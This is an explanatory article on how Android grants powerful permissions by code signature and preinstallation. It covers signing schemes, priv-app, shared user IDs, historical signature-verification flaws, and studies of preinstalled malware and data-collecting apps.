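# Android signature and privileged permissions: granting access by who made the code

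## How Android knows who made an app

Android is an operating system for phones, tablets, televisions, cars and other devices. Google leads its development and publishes the core code as the Android Open Source Project, and hundreds of device makers build their own versions from it. An app needs a permission for most things that could expose or harm the user, such as reading the phone's location. For many permissions, the user decides in a dialog called a consent prompt. Android grants some of the most powerful permissions without asking the user, based on the app's code provenance, meaning where the software comes from. The app's cryptographic signature or the way it reached the device shows its provenance.

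### One user ID per app

On a desktop computer, a program has traditionally run with all the powers of the person who is logged in. Ransomware can therefore encrypt that person's files without breaking any of the system's rules, because the person's account is allowed to rewrite them. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), Google's account of Android's design, uses this example to explain why Android treats each app as a separate party with limited powers of its own.

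The separation reuses an old feature of Linux, the kernel (core program) on which Android runs. Linux gives each human user of a machine a number, the user ID, and keeps users out of each other's private files. Android instead assigns a user ID to each app and runs the app in its own process under that number. This isolation is called the app sandbox. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of an app A that tries to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission, and fails because its user ID lacks the privileges. Because the kernel enforces the sandbox, it works the same way whatever language an app is written in. Android's own apps run in sandboxes too. On a properly configured device, an app generally has to compromise the kernel to break out of its sandbox.

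### Permissions and protection levels

A sandboxed app would be of little use if it could never access anything outside its sandbox. A map app, for example, needs the phone's location. A permission is a named right to one such kind of access. An app requests permissions by listing them in its manifest, a file in the app package that describes the app, but listing a permission doesn't guarantee that Android will grant it.

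When the app later requests a position from the location service, the service checks whether the app's user ID holds the location permission. The service has to do this itself because no app code can be trusted, according to *Android permissions for system developers*, a guide for people who work on the operating system.

Any app can define a permission to guard something it offers, and so can the system. Whoever defines it attaches a protection level, the label that decides how Android grants it:

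- Android grants a normal permission automatically when the user installs the app. Internet access works this way. The request still leaves a record of which apps are able to send data out.
- A dangerous permission covers private data or sensitive functions, such as location or the camera. The user has to approve it in a consent prompt while using the app.
- Android grants a signature permission only to apps signed with the same key as the app that defines it. No prompt appears. Configuring the phone's network interfaces is one of the actions behind this level.

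Some signature permissions also carry a "privileged" flag, which opens them to certain apps that the device maker preinstalled.

### Signing an app

The signature level only works if Android can identify who made each app. It does this through app signing, and every app must be signed before a device will install it.

1. The developer generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key lets anyone check them.
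2. The developer puts the public key into a certificate, a small file that pairs a key with a name, and signs the certificate with the matching private key. This makes it a self-signed certificate.
3. The developer's tools compute a hash of the app file, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. They sign the hash with the private key and insert the signature and certificate into the file.
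4. At installation, a part of Android called the Package Manager recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If they disagree, it rejects the app.

Android differs from the web at step 2. A browser normally accepts a website's certificate only if a recognised certificate authority has vouched for it. Android has no such requirement, and the Android Open Source Project states that developers can make their certificates without anyone's help or permission. The certificate can carry any name. For example, the sample command in the project's *Sign builds for release* creates a certificate for Yoyodyne, Inc., of San Narciso, California, a fictional company from Thomas Pynchon's novels.

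Step 4 has become stricter. The original signing scheme did not cover some of the file, including metadata of the ZIP archive that holds the app. Since Android 7.0, a newer scheme has covered everything except the block that contains the signature. Removing the newer signature does not make Android fall back on the old check, because the old signature records that a newer one should be present, so Android rejects the file.

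None of this confirms that the phone has the right key to begin with. When an app is first installed, Android has no earlier key to compare its key with, so it accepts the key and stores it. Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's security model offers no defence if someone swaps the app for another on its way to a new user.

Starting with an app's first update, Android checks that each new version has the same signer as the installed one. Otherwise, the new version cannot replace the app and take over its data. Until Android 9, developers had to keep the same key for the life of the app, even after a thief had copied the key. Developers can now switch to a new key by using the old one to sign a statement that authorizes the new one.

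By default, Android has been able to check that version 2 of an app comes from the holder of the key that signed version 1, but not who that holder is. The app's formal name, its package name, also does little to identify the developer, because two developers can choose the same one.

### Google's registry of developers

In 2026 Google began to attach verified identities to those keys. According to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*, developers verify who they are and then register each package name with a fingerprint of the signing certificate. If the name is already in use, they must also prove that they hold the key by adding a snippet of text from Google to an app file and signing the file. When several developers use the same name, Google gives priority to the key used to sign more than half of the known installations.

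The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from participating stores. It applies to certified devices, which Google has approved to carry its own apps and services. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the requirement will expand worldwide from January 2027, first for apps from seven distributors and over the following months for apps from every source. Registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations.

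A user can still install an unregistered app after changing a setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Installing the app from a connected computer with ADB, Android's developer tool, avoids the wait. Students and hobbyists can register without government identification if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices.

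This departs from the security model that Mayrhofer and colleagues described for Android 11, in which one of the five rules was that nobody needs to vet developers centrally. The signature check has not changed. A separate Google service looks up the registration, so an app can have a valid signature and still be unregistered.

Google argues that the registry will make developers more accountable, because a developer whose malicious app it has taken down will find it harder to come back under a new name. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) cites a Google analysis that found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from Google Play, where identity checks have applied since 2023. Google also scans the apps on Play, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to identity checks. Frey likens registration to an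 airport's identity check, which is separate from the screening of bags. Google will be "confirming who the developer is, not reviewing the content of their app".

### The platform key

Device makers sign software too. Every Android system has a central package called "android", which contains the core system server and defines the platform's own permissions. The device maker signs this package with the platform key, and the matching public certificate is called the platform certificate. Each device maker has to create its own key and certificate because each signs its own build of Android.

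The signature level does the rest. Android grants a signature permission to apps with the same signer as the app that defines it, and the core package defines the permissions for the system's most sensitive functions. So an app signed with the platform key qualifies for permissions that an outside developer's app can almost never get. The Android Open Source Project calls such an app platform-signed, and it need not have come with the phone: the user may have installed it later. (Android 15 narrowed what those later arrivals can get, partly closing a route that leaked keys had opened.)

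The platform key and the key that signs whole system updates serve different purposes. An update package replaces parts of the operating system, and the phone checks it against a separate store of certificates, typically once in the running system and again in recovery, the small standalone system that installs the update. In the example in the Android Open Source Project's signing guide, the platform key signs the core package and the phone app, while another key, the release key, signs update packages. If the device maker keeps the two keys separate, a thief with only the platform key could make an app that the phone treats as the maker's own, but could not make a system update that the phone would accept.

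The manufacturer also has to replace the test keys that come with Android's source code, because those keys are public. If a phone shipped with them, anyone could sign an app as the manufacturer.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows only that someone who held a particular private key signed these exact bytes. It is no evidence that the code is safe, competently written, or works in the interest of the phone's owner.

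Suppose the developer of Tidebook, an invented tide-table app, signs every version with the same key. A stranger copies the app, adds code that steals passwords, and puts the result on a download site. The changed file no longer matches the developer's signature, so the stranger signs it again with a new key. On a phone that already has Tidebook, Android refuses to install the copy over the original because the signer is different. On a phone that has never had Tidebook, the copy passes the signature check because the stranger's signature is valid.

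Suppose the developer sells Tidebook and its signing key to an advertising company. The next version sends each user's location to a data broker every ten minutes. It installs as an ordinary update, and users who granted the location permission to get tide information aren't asked again. Or suppose the developer keeps the app but makes a mistake that lets other apps get the user's location from Tidebook. That version also has a valid signature. In both cases the phone has correctly established where the code came from, but the user is worse off.

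An app's signature identifies whoever signed it, who may not be its author. The Android Open Source Project allows a device maker, a mobile operator or an app store to sign an app on someone else's behalf. Signing is supposed to stop third parties, including the store, from altering an app without the developer's agreement, but it can't stop a third party that holds the key.

### Consent and provenance as grounds for access

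Android can thus give an app access to something either because the user agreed or because the code comes from an approved source.

Consent suits questions that only the user can answer. Tidebook should have someone's location only if that person wants tide times for the nearest harbour, which a signature can't show. The guide *Android permissions for system developers* treats handing over private data without explicit consent as a violation of trust. It also says the request should come when the user can see the reason for it, for example just after pressing a button to find the nearest cash machine. Users can later reverse their decision in the settings.

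But people are poor judges of many permission requests. Early versions of Android presented all of an app's permissions at installation, and Google dropped that approach in Android 6.0 after concluding that users were not equipped to decide at that point. People also stop reading prompts when there are too many. Mayrhofer and colleagues conclude that an operating system must not pass a difficult problem on to its user. For example, hardly anyone could give a considered answer to a prompt asking whether a system component may configure the network interfaces, and a wrong "no" might leave the phone without a connection.

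Android can grant an app a permission based on who made it, without asking the user. The argument for this is strongest with the device maker's own software, because the maker built the operating system and could have put the same capabilities directly into it. Refusing a permission to the maker's phone app would therefore give the user very little protection.

That argument is about what the maker intends, but an app can do harm that its maker never intended. Anyone who exploits a flaw in the phone app, for example, can use its permissions. Mayrhofer and colleagues accept that the platform would have too much power if it were treated as a single party, because it would both give consent and enforce everyone else's. They instead treat it as many components, each kept in check by others. On that view, each permission must be justified by the work the component does, and the maker's signature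 is not a reason to give a component every power the maker has.

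## The original grant rules, 2008 to 2016

From its first public version in 2008, Android could grant a permission to an app signed with the right key without asking the user. It could also do so for apps that came with the phone, even those that another company had written and signed. Google narrowed this second rule in 2013, but device makers could still give powerful permissions to other companies' apps.

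### signature and signatureOrSystem

Android grants a signature-level permission only to apps that have the same signer as the app that defined it. A second level, signatureOrSystem, also accepted any app in the system image, regardless of who signed it. The system image is the copy of the operating system and bundled apps that the device maker puts on the phone.

Phones often carry software from several companies, each with its own signing key. According to *permission element*, a page in Google's Android Developers documentation, signatureOrSystem was meant for special situations in which several vendors build apps into one system image and need to share particular features. The signature level doesn't work for those apps because their keys differ. The device maker could sign them all with the platform key, but that would give them more access than accepting them because of their location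 in the system image, since each app would then qualify for every signature permission the platform defines.

Google advised developers to avoid signatureOrSystem, since signature was enough for most needs and worked wherever an app was installed. But Android's own developers used signatureOrSystem for some very powerful permissions. In an early batch of changes, the Android Open Source Project moved INSTALL_PACKAGES and DELETE_PACKAGES, which let an app install and remove other apps, from signature to signatureOrSystem, without giving a reason. The change let an outside company's app store install apps by itself if the device maker included the store in the system image.

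### The case for not asking the user

The strongest argument for skipping consent is that the device maker controls the operating system, including the consent prompt. A prompt can protect users from an app developer, but a dishonest device maker could ignore a "no", because the maker's own code displays the prompt, records the answer and enforces it.

The designers also doubted that users could judge these permissions. If apps could ask for INSTALL_PACKAGES in a dialog, malware could ask for it too, and some users would agree. Without a dialog, users can't be persuaded to grant it. Mayrhofer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Android's design as a whole, arguing that an app that can't act with all of the user's powers can't trick the user into letting it read another app's data. They add that Android sometimes leaves out functions useful to experts because those functions would be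 dangerous for the average user.

A consent prompt should confirm something the user has just tried to do, according to the guide *Android permissions for system developers*. A system component that sets up a network connection in the background is not responding to a user action, so any prompt would appear without context.

The last argument concerns a phone's first boot, when users expect it to receive calls straight away. Some permissions also have to be in place before Android can ask the user anything. For example, the package installer, which installs downloaded apps, is itself an app. The guide's sample output shows that it already has INSTALL_PACKAGES and MANAGE_USERS as install-time permissions. If it needed the user's consent first, another program would have to ask for it and would need the power to record the answer.

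Together, these arguments make a good case for the phone's essential software, but signatureOrSystem covered much more. The maker's control of the operating system is evidence that it chose to include an outside company's app, but not that it wrote or even inspected the code. The first-boot argument applies only to parts the phone can't work without, so it doesn't cover a bundled game. Under the guide's own rules for private data, default grants for app categories such as the browser and the SMS app are only for the most basic phone functions, "not for all pre-installed apps". If users can't judge a request, Android has a reason not to ask them, but it could just as well refuse the permission as grant it.

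Leaving users out also takes a choice away from those who know what they want. In 2013 Google restricted BATTERY_STATS, the permission to collect battery statistics, to system apps and apps with the right signature. Knispel (2013), who wrote BetterBatteryStats, an app that shows detailed battery use, objected in *Change in the definition of BATTERY_STATS permission and impact on apps* that this cut off the app's data. People had installed the app to see that data, but Android now gave them no prompt to allow access. Knispel could not find the change in any changelog.

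### The priv-app folder

Under signatureOrSystem, a bundled game could request INSTALL_PACKAGES on the same terms as the phone's own settings app. An attacker who found a flaw in the game could then use the permission. Each additional bundled app increased this risk, whether or not it needed special access.

Android 4.4, released in 2013, limited which bundled apps could hold signatureOrSystem permissions. *Some system apps are more system than others*, the code change that introduced the rule, created a folder named /system/priv-app, whose apps remained eligible. Apps in the ordinary folder, /system/app, lost their eligibility unless they had the platform certificate. Tate, the Android engineer who wrote the change, wanted to leave attackers fewer bundled apps they could use to reach protected operations. Yong asked about the folders on a developer forum in *What's the difference of /system/app/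 and /system/priv-app in Kitkat?* (2013), and Tate replied that the change also gave manufacturers more control over what bundled software could access.

Android already marked every app on the system image with a "system" flag. In a small code change, Tate added a hidden "privileged" flag for apps in the new folder and made the permission check test for that flag instead.

The Android Open Source Project's code shows that the same change also tightened access to the user's online accounts. Until then, the service that manages accounts let any app on the system image obtain authentication tokens, which allow an app to use an account without its password. From Android 4.4, only privileged apps had this access automatically. Other apps needed an explicit grant, unless they handled sign-in for that type of account.

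Tate also prevented updates to a privileged app from adding privileged permissions that the preinstalled version didn't request. Tate's *Fix permission privilege w.r.t. updated system apps* describes this restriction as intentional. Without it, a device maker might approve an app with modest permissions, only for an update to gain the power to install software. But the rule doesn't restrict the update's code, so a new version can use an existing permission for a new purpose.

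Device makers still decided which apps went into priv-app. The guide for system developers warns that a privileged app can be "really any app", including one from an outside company. It says device makers commonly preinstall such apps as privileged, though it advises against this. It also discourages Android's developers from giving a permission the privileged level unless something else restricts which apps can get it.

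The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules made parts of the permission system compulsory for device makers. By around the time of Android 7, makers could grant privileged permissions only to apps preloaded in a privileged folder, though they chose which apps to put there. They could not remove or alter Android's own permissions, but they could define additional ones under other names. Until Android 8.0 introduced allowlists, makers had little control over which privileged permissions each of these apps received.

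### What signature|privileged means

In Android 6.0, Google deprecated the name signatureOrSystem in favour of signature|privileged, which consists of a base type, signature, and a flag, privileged. The vertical bar means "or", so an app needs either the right signature or a place in priv-app. Mayrhofer and colleagues give the example of BLUETOOTH_PRIVILEGED, which Android can grant to a privileged app that isn't signed with the platform key.

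The code in Android 4.4 follows the same logic. It first compares signatures and grants the permission if they match. If they don't, it checks whether the permission is also available to system apps and, if so, whether the requesting app is privileged.

Other flags can add more ways to qualify for a permission. WRITE_SECURE_SETTINGS, which protects settings such as the phone's location mode, had the label signature|system|development in Android 4.4. The development flag lets anyone with access to the phone grant the permission from a connected computer. The guide strongly discourages the flag because it removes any guarantee the permission would otherwise provide.

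The table applies the rules in force from Android 4.4 until Android 8.0. It uses INSTALL_PACKAGES as the example of a signature|privileged permission and ASSOCIATE_INPUT_DEVICE_TO_DISPLAY_BY_PORT as the example of a signature permission. The Android Open Source Project lists the latter at the signature level. It is for linking an input device, such as a touchscreen, to a particular display. It was added later, but the signature rule is the same.

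| App requesting the permission | ASSOCIATE_INPUT_DEVICE_TO_DISPLAY_BY_PORT (signature) | INSTALL_PACKAGES (signature\|privileged) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-signed app that the user installed | Granted, because the signature matches | Granted, because the signature matches |
| Outside company's app in priv-app, signed with that company's key | Refused, because the signature does not match | Granted, because the app is in priv-app |
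| Ordinary download, signed with its developer's key | Refused | Refused |

If the device maker had put the outside company's app in /system/app, Android 4.3 would have granted it INSTALL_PACKAGES and Android 4.4 would have refused. The move to priv-app did not affect platform-signed apps, which qualified by signature wherever they were installed.

### Apps that share a user ID

Android normally gives every app its own user ID, but it assigns two apps the same one if both name the same shared user ID in their manifests and have the same signature. The apps can then read each other's private files and run in the same process. Each app also gets the permissions granted to the other, because Android tracks permissions by user ID.

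Suppose the developer of Tidebook also publishes Harbour Chat, another invented app. The user lets Tidebook read the phone's location and Harbour Chat read the contacts. If the apps share a user ID, each can read both. The user made two separate decisions, and neither prompt covered the combination.

Some developers used shared IDs for convenience. In *shareduserid deprecated but how to migrate*, a developer explains that the free and paid versions of an app shared an ID so that customers could keep their data when they upgraded.

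Device makers could use a shared user ID to give an app far greater access. The manifest of Android's core package in the Android Open Source Project sets its shared user ID to android.uid.system. A platform-signed app could request that ID and run as part of the system. Mayrhofer and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of the original sandbox, because processes with the system's user ID were exempt from Android's permission checks, so the protection level of an individual permission hardly mattered for them.

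Shared IDs also weakened the priv-app rule. A user-installed app with the same signature as a privileged app could join that app's user ID and gain privileges without being in the priv-app folder. Once Android had allowlists, this could also make the phone crash repeatedly, because the lists didn't cover the new app's requests. In about 2022, Fan's *reject data apps using privileged sharedUserId* made Android refuse to install such an app if it requests privileged permissions.

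Google had already deprecated shared user IDs in Android 10, saying they made the Package Manager behave unpredictably. It recommended that apps exchange data through services and content providers, which are standard ways for one app to offer functions or data to another.

### Flaws in the signature check

These rules work only if Android correctly identifies who signed an app. Between 2013 and 2017, security researchers disclosed three major flaws in how it did this. An attacker could exploit any of them without stealing a signing key or breaking the cryptography.

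The first became known as the "master key" bug. In July 2013, Forristal reported in *Uncovering Android Master Key That Makes 99% of Devices Vulnerable* that an attacker could change an app's code without invalidating its signature, so the altered app could pass for the original. Forristal, the chief technology officer of Bluebox Security, estimated that the bug affected nearly 900 million devices. The greatest danger came from apps that ran with the system's user ID. Device makers had given this ID to their own apps and to some from partners, such as Cisco's AnyConnect. To demonstrate the bug, Bluebox altered one of HTC's apps on an HTC phone and gained access to every permission on the device.

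*Subverting Android package verification* (Edge, 2013) explained that if an app package contained two files with the same name, Android could check one and run the other, because two parts of the system read the package differently. Bluebox reported the bug in February, and by 18 February Google's internal code included a four-line patch that stopped Android from accepting duplicate names. By 10 July, the Samsung Galaxy S4 was the only phone reported to have received the patch. Google Play blocked packages altered in this way, so the risk was mainly to people who installed apps from elsewhere.

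Edge pointed out that an altered app had no more power than the genuine one. The harm came from the false identity, since people expect a phone maker's app not to spy on them. Edge concluded that every step in signing and packaging needs scrutiny, as well as the cryptography. By August, according to Internet News' *Black Hat* (2013), Forristal knew of at least four variants of the bug and considered "master key" a misnomer for a family of bugs.

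The Fake ID flaw let an app pretend to come from a different company. A certificate can name another certificate as its issuer, and *Android Fake ID Vulnerability* (Forristal, 2014) reported that Android did not verify this claim. Some components did their own checks by searching an app's certificate chain for a certificate they trusted. A malicious app could pass these checks by including the trusted company's public certificate and naming it as the issuer of the app's own certificate.

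The consequences depended on which company the app impersonated. On Android 4.3 and earlier, an app posing as Adobe's could run its code inside other apps by pretending to be a browser plugin. An app posing as Google Wallet could reach the chip used for contactless payments. SecurityWeek reported that on some older phones, an app posing as software from 3LM, which made device-management tools, could take full control of the device. Users got no notice in any of these cases. A prompt might have let them object, though one that displayed the name "Adobe" could also have reassured them.

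eWeek's *Fake ID Flaw Puts Android Users at Risk* reported that Forristal attributed the missing check to developer convenience. Most Android developers signed their own certificates, so they had no outside issuer to verify. Google sent device makers a patch and released it publicly on 21 May 2014. Android 4.4 was already immune to the Adobe impersonation because Google had replaced the component that loaded those plugins.

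The third flaw, Janus, again let an attacker alter an app without invalidating its signature. Guardsquare's *Janus Vulnerability CVE-2017-13156 in Android* (2017) describes how a single file could be both a signed app package and a separate program. Android checked the signature on the package but ran the program. The altered file could pass as an update to an installed app and inherit that app's permissions. If it replaced a powerful system app, the attacker might gain control of the device.

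Janus could affect only users who installed the false update from outside Google Play. Guardsquare, which sells app-protection software, knew of no attacks using the flaw. It reported Janus to Google on 31 July 2017. Google sent a patch to its partners in November and listed the bug in its December security bulletin. Android's newer signing scheme already protected apps that used it on Android 7.0 or later, because it covered the bytes that the old scheme ignored. Apps with only the old signature remained vulnerable on phones running Android 5.0 or later until the device maker delivered the patch.

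## What preinstalled apps did with their permissions, 2016 to 2026

The flaws that Forristal and others found let an attacker's app pass for a trusted company's. But preinstalled apps caused problems even when Android identified them correctly. Device makers often hadn't written these apps, and researchers found some that carried malware, collected personal data or let other apps use their permissions.

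### How outside code gets onto a new phone

Few device makers write all the software on their phones. Chip makers such as MediaTek supply programs for their hardware. Mobile operators add apps to the phones they sell, and advertising companies make deals to have software preloaded. Contractors write features that Android's published code lacks. Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2019) explains that a device maker wanting face unlock, for example, may send its whole system image to a contractor, which adds the feature and sends the image back.

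*An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software* (Gamba, Rashed and colleagues, 2019) found 1,200 signing certificates on preinstalled apps from 214 phone brands, and 460 of them belonged to companies other than phone makers. MediaTek's certificates appeared on phones from 17 brands.

Android thus often treats an app as made by the device maker when the maker has only accepted it. For privileged permissions, acceptance into the priv-app folder was enough. The maker's own apps can also contain outside libraries, ready-made code that developers add to their programs. A library runs with all the permissions of the app that contains it, and the app's signature doesn't show who wrote the library. Gamba and colleagues found 806 apps containing a Facebook library. Facebook had signed only 98 of them, while device makers had signed 293 and operators 30.

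### A survey of 82,501 apps

Gamba and colleagues couldn't buy every model of phone, so they published an app called Firmware Scanner on Google Play and relied on volunteers to run it. The app computed a hash of each preinstalled file and uploaded only the files the researchers didn't already have. They received files from 2,748 people in 130 countries, covering 1,742 phone models and 82,501 apps. They left out 321 phones whose owners might have modified the system. Lumen, another app of theirs, had recorded network traffic from 1,055 of the preinstalled apps.

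Most of this software had received little outside scrutiny. Only 9% of the package names were on Google Play. Of the apps that weren't, 74% showed no sign of receiving updates, and many had gone five years or more without one.

The researchers counted 4,845 custom permissions, which device makers, operators and other companies had added to Android's own. Phone makers had defined most of them, often for services such as managing a company's phones. An app with access to protected data can use a custom permission to share that data with other apps, which can get around Android's rules. For example, preinstalled apps on phones from seven brands offered a location permission associated with Baidu, a Chinese internet company. An app with this permission might be able to find the phone's location without Android's own location permission, and therefore without a consent prompt.

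The survey also identified 334 libraries for advertising, analytics and social networks. Advertising libraries appeared in 11,935 apps. Asus phones had an analytics library called Appsee, which lets a developer record the user's screen and upload the recording.

Known malware was rare and mostly on cheap phones, though the researchers found some on expensive ones. Some other behaviour was merely odd. Under certain conditions, one well-known manufacturer's service blocked 56 websites, most of them about phone reviews and performance tests, and disabled any of 103 performance-testing apps that the user had installed.

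Gamba and colleagues often couldn't establish who had made an app, because a self-signed certificate can carry any name. The only name on 115 certificates was "Android", and some certificates named Google on apps that Google had certainly not signed. Phones from 21 brands carried apps signed with debug certificates, which development tools generate automatically for testing. The signature rule still works with such certificates, but users and regulators may have no way to find out who owns the signing key.

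The survey had other gaps. The researchers couldn't always tell whether malware had come with the phone or had infected the system partition later. Their automated analysis covered about half of the package names. It showed what an app's code could do, which is not always what the app does. For example, 22% of the analysed apps had code that could read the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the device. The researchers also didn't check which of the requested permissions the phones had granted.

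Few owners could have known what the preinstalled apps were doing. The researchers bought six new phones from a large Spanish shop, and three showed no privacy policy from the manufacturer when first switched on. The other three had policies that mentioned data collection, but an owner who refused the terms could not have used the phone.

### Two later studies

Sutter and Tellenbach, in *FirmwareDroid* (2023), downloaded whole system images from official websites because volunteers' phones can't supply a complete copy of the system. Their software unpacked 5,728 images and found 75,141 different apps. Signature permissions made up 88% of the permissions in the apps' manifests, and dangerous permissions less than 4%. Preinstalled apps therefore mostly request permissions that Android never asks the user to approve, though a manifest shows only what an app requests.

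Sutter and Tellenbach also found advertising trackers in 24,597 of 850,147 copies of apps, or 2.9%. They report the share as 20.53%, but that figure mistakenly adds together the separate percentages for seven firmware suppliers. Google's firmware had the highest share, at nearly 12%, and most of the trackers in it were Google's own. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy, had none.

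The researchers used only firmware that they could verify as official, and many leading device makers don't publish theirs. The sample therefore consists of Google's firmware and six independent versions of Android, with nothing from Samsung or Xiaomi, and provides little evidence about the commercial deals that Gamba and colleagues found.

Diallo, Diop and colleagues (2025), in *Security Evaluation of Android apps in budget African Mobile Devices*, studied seven phones from the Infinix, Tecno and itel brands, which sell for under $100. All three belong to Transsion, which had about half of the African smartphone market in 2023. The researchers copied 1,544 preinstalled apps from the phones and searched the code for security problems:

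- 249 apps (16%) had components that gave access to sensitive data and that any other app could open.
- 145 (9%) leaked sensitive data.
- 79 could read, send or delete text messages.
- 33 could install other apps without telling the user.

Not all of these apps are dangerous. The researchers counted an app as leaking the user's location whether it sent the location over the internet or only wrote it to the phone's log or the app's own storage. App stores and updaters have to install software, so being able to do so isn't evidence of abuse. The researchers didn't run the apps. They also had no phones from other companies for comparison, so the study can't show whether cheap phones are worse than expensive ones.

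### Malware in the system image

Triada shows how malware can use a signature permission without having the right signature. When the security company Kaspersky first described it in 2016, Triada took control of phones by exploiting security flaws and then installed apps that displayed ads. The exploits didn't work on newer phones. By the summer of 2017, its developers were getting it into system images before the phones went on sale.

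Google believes that a contractor using the name Yehuo or Blazefire infected system images it received from device makers. Google didn't name the makers, but SiliconANGLE's *Google admits some Android phones shipped with malware* (2019) cites an earlier report of infections on phones from Leagoo, Doogee, Vertex, Advan, Cherry Mobile and others.

The attackers behind Triada changed the function that apps use to write to the system log so that it also called Triada's code. Apps write to the log many times a second, so Triada ran almost constantly, inside whichever app was writing and with that app's permissions.

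Triada checked which app was on the screen because users were less likely to be suspicious of an ad if they had a browser open. This required GET_REAL_TASKS, a signature permission for platform-signed apps. Triada's developers didn't have the platform key, so they ran code inside System UI, a preinstalled app that already had the permission. They also ran code inside the Google Play app so that the apps Triada installed appeared to come from Google's store.

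Android had granted GET_REAL_TASKS correctly, since System UI had the right signature. The malware was in the system code that every app used, so a stricter rule about which apps could hold the permission would have helped only if it excluded System UI.

In 2019 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, counted reports since 2016 of preinstalled malware on up to 141 phone models. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2025) reports that Kaspersky found a new version of Triada in counterfeit phones, with over 2,600 infections in Russia in two weeks of March 2025. The shops selling the phones may not have known they were infected. Finland's national cybersecurity centre, NCSC-FI, reports that another malware family, BadBox 2.0, can get onto cheap devices on the production line, though it also spreads through malicious apps.

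In February 2026 Kaspersky reported a similar backdoor, called Keenadu, in tablets from several manufacturers. Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer* describes how it got into tablets made by Alldocube. Alldocube publishes its firmware, so the researchers could examine old versions. For one model, they found Keenadu in the version dated 18 August 2023 and in all the later ones they examined, including some released after Alldocube had publicly acknowledged malware in one of its tablets. The first firmware for a related model was clean, but every later version up to May 2024 was infected, so owners who installed those updates also installed the backdoor.

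All of the infected images had valid signatures, so an attacker who broke into Alldocube's update server would also have needed the signing keys to produce them. Kaspersky therefore thinks the malware was probably already in the source code when the manufacturer built the firmware. It was in a folder for MediaTek's software, disguised as a MediaTek component that doesn't exist. The manufacturers may not have known it was there.

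Like Triada, Keenadu hides in Android's logging function. It loads a copy of itself into every app that starts. Another part runs inside the system server, the process that controls the whole system, and can grant any permission to any app. On an infected tablet, protection levels no longer restrict the malware or the apps it grants permissions to.

Keenadu's operators have mostly used it for advertising fraud, such as redirecting searches and clicking on advertisements. It runs additional modules only if its operators have signed them.

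Kaspersky recorded 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu or one of its modules. Some modules also spread through ordinary apps, so this isn't a count of infected tablets. Several of these apps, made for smart cameras, were on Google Play until Kaspersky alerted Google, and had over 300,000 downloads in total. *Android devices ship with firmware level malware*, from Sophos, reports that the company's analysts also detected Keenadu activity on multiple devices in late February.

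### Personal data and the software updater

Device makers sometimes knowingly install an outside company's app that does its job but also collects data without users' consent. Shanghai Adups Technology supplied an app that downloads and installs system updates, which requires extensive access to the phone. Gamba and colleagues found it on phones from 55 brands. The app sent personal data to Adups and to advertising companies.

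Johnson, Stavrou and Benameur presented details at the Black Hat security conference in 2017, in a talk called *All Your SMS & Contacts Belong to ADUPS & Others*. The affected phones included the popular BLU R1 HD. Amazon responded by removing BLU's phones from a range it sold to Prime members.

Adups had signed the app and phone makers had chosen to include it, so its provenance was genuine. But an updater doesn't need to share personal data with advertisers in order to replace system files. Gamba and colleagues found an even more extreme case in an updater from another company, Redstone. It installed apps silently and could report about 50 kinds of data, including the phone's location, the number of calls and texts, and how much the owner used each app.

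Sometimes the device maker collects the data itself. Diallo and colleagues found an app on Transsion's phones that sends the phone's coordinates, IMEI and SIM card identity to a server. The server addresses in the code are on transsion.com, the manufacturer's own domain, although the paper describes the recipient as an external third party. The addresses contain the words "SaleStatistics", so the app may be meant for counting sales, which wouldn't require each buyer's exact location. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, didn't flag the app.

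### The confused deputy

An app made in good faith can also accidentally let others use its permissions. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. It occurs when a program with special authority acts on a request from someone who lacks that authority, without checking who made the request.

On Android, this can happen when an app exports a component, which lets other apps open or use it. Suppose a privileged app exports a component that records sound. Tidebook, the invented tide-table app, has no microphone permission, but it can use the component to make a recording. Android checks the privileged app's permission and allows the recording. To prevent this, the privileged app's developer has to restrict the component, for example by requiring any app that uses it to have a particular permission.

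Gamba and colleagues found a real app much like this one on phones from two large manufacturers. Operators used it to give customers remote technical support. It could record audio and video, browse files and change settings, and other apps could use its main service. In the survey, 4,591 apps potentially exposed at least one service. Many of these services may be harmless, since apps often export components on purpose. According to Sutter and Tellenbach, a more targeted search using the analysis tool FirmScope found 3,483 flaws in preinstalled apps that could give an attacker extra privileges.

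Showcase, which came preinstalled on Google's Pixel phones, is the best-known recent example of a preinstalled app with privileges that others might use. The software company Smith Micro made it for Verizon, a US mobile operator, to demonstrate phones in its shops. In 2024 the security company iVerify reported that, once the app was switched on, an attacker could exploit it to inject code or install spyware. One route was a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone on the network alters the data an app receives. As in the usual confused deputy problem, the attacker uses permissions that the phone gave to another app, here Showcase, but does so from the network instead of from an app on the phone.

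According to iVerify, the app had been on a large share of Pixels worldwide since September 2017, although only Verizon had a use for it. Security Affairs' *Millions of Pixel devices can be hacked* says that it required dozens of permissions and that users couldn't uninstall it in the normal way.

Google disputed that this was a vulnerability in Android or the Pixel. SC Media's *Google Pixel phones embedded with insecure 3rd party APK, researchers say* quotes Google's reply that an attacker would need physical possession of the phone and its password, and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the app. Showcase was off by default. iVerify's researchers thought there might be several ways to switch it on, only one of which required physical access, but the public accounts don't describe a successful remote attack.

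Showcase was therefore probably little danger to most owners, and iVerify, which sells software for detecting such apps, had an interest in emphasising the risk. But Google had no good reason to put the app on phones that would never be in a Verizon shop. Palantir, a data-analysis company that worked with iVerify to discover the problem, told The Record that it would stop using Android devices over the next few years, partly because of Showcase. Google said it would remove the app from all Pixels that still received updates.

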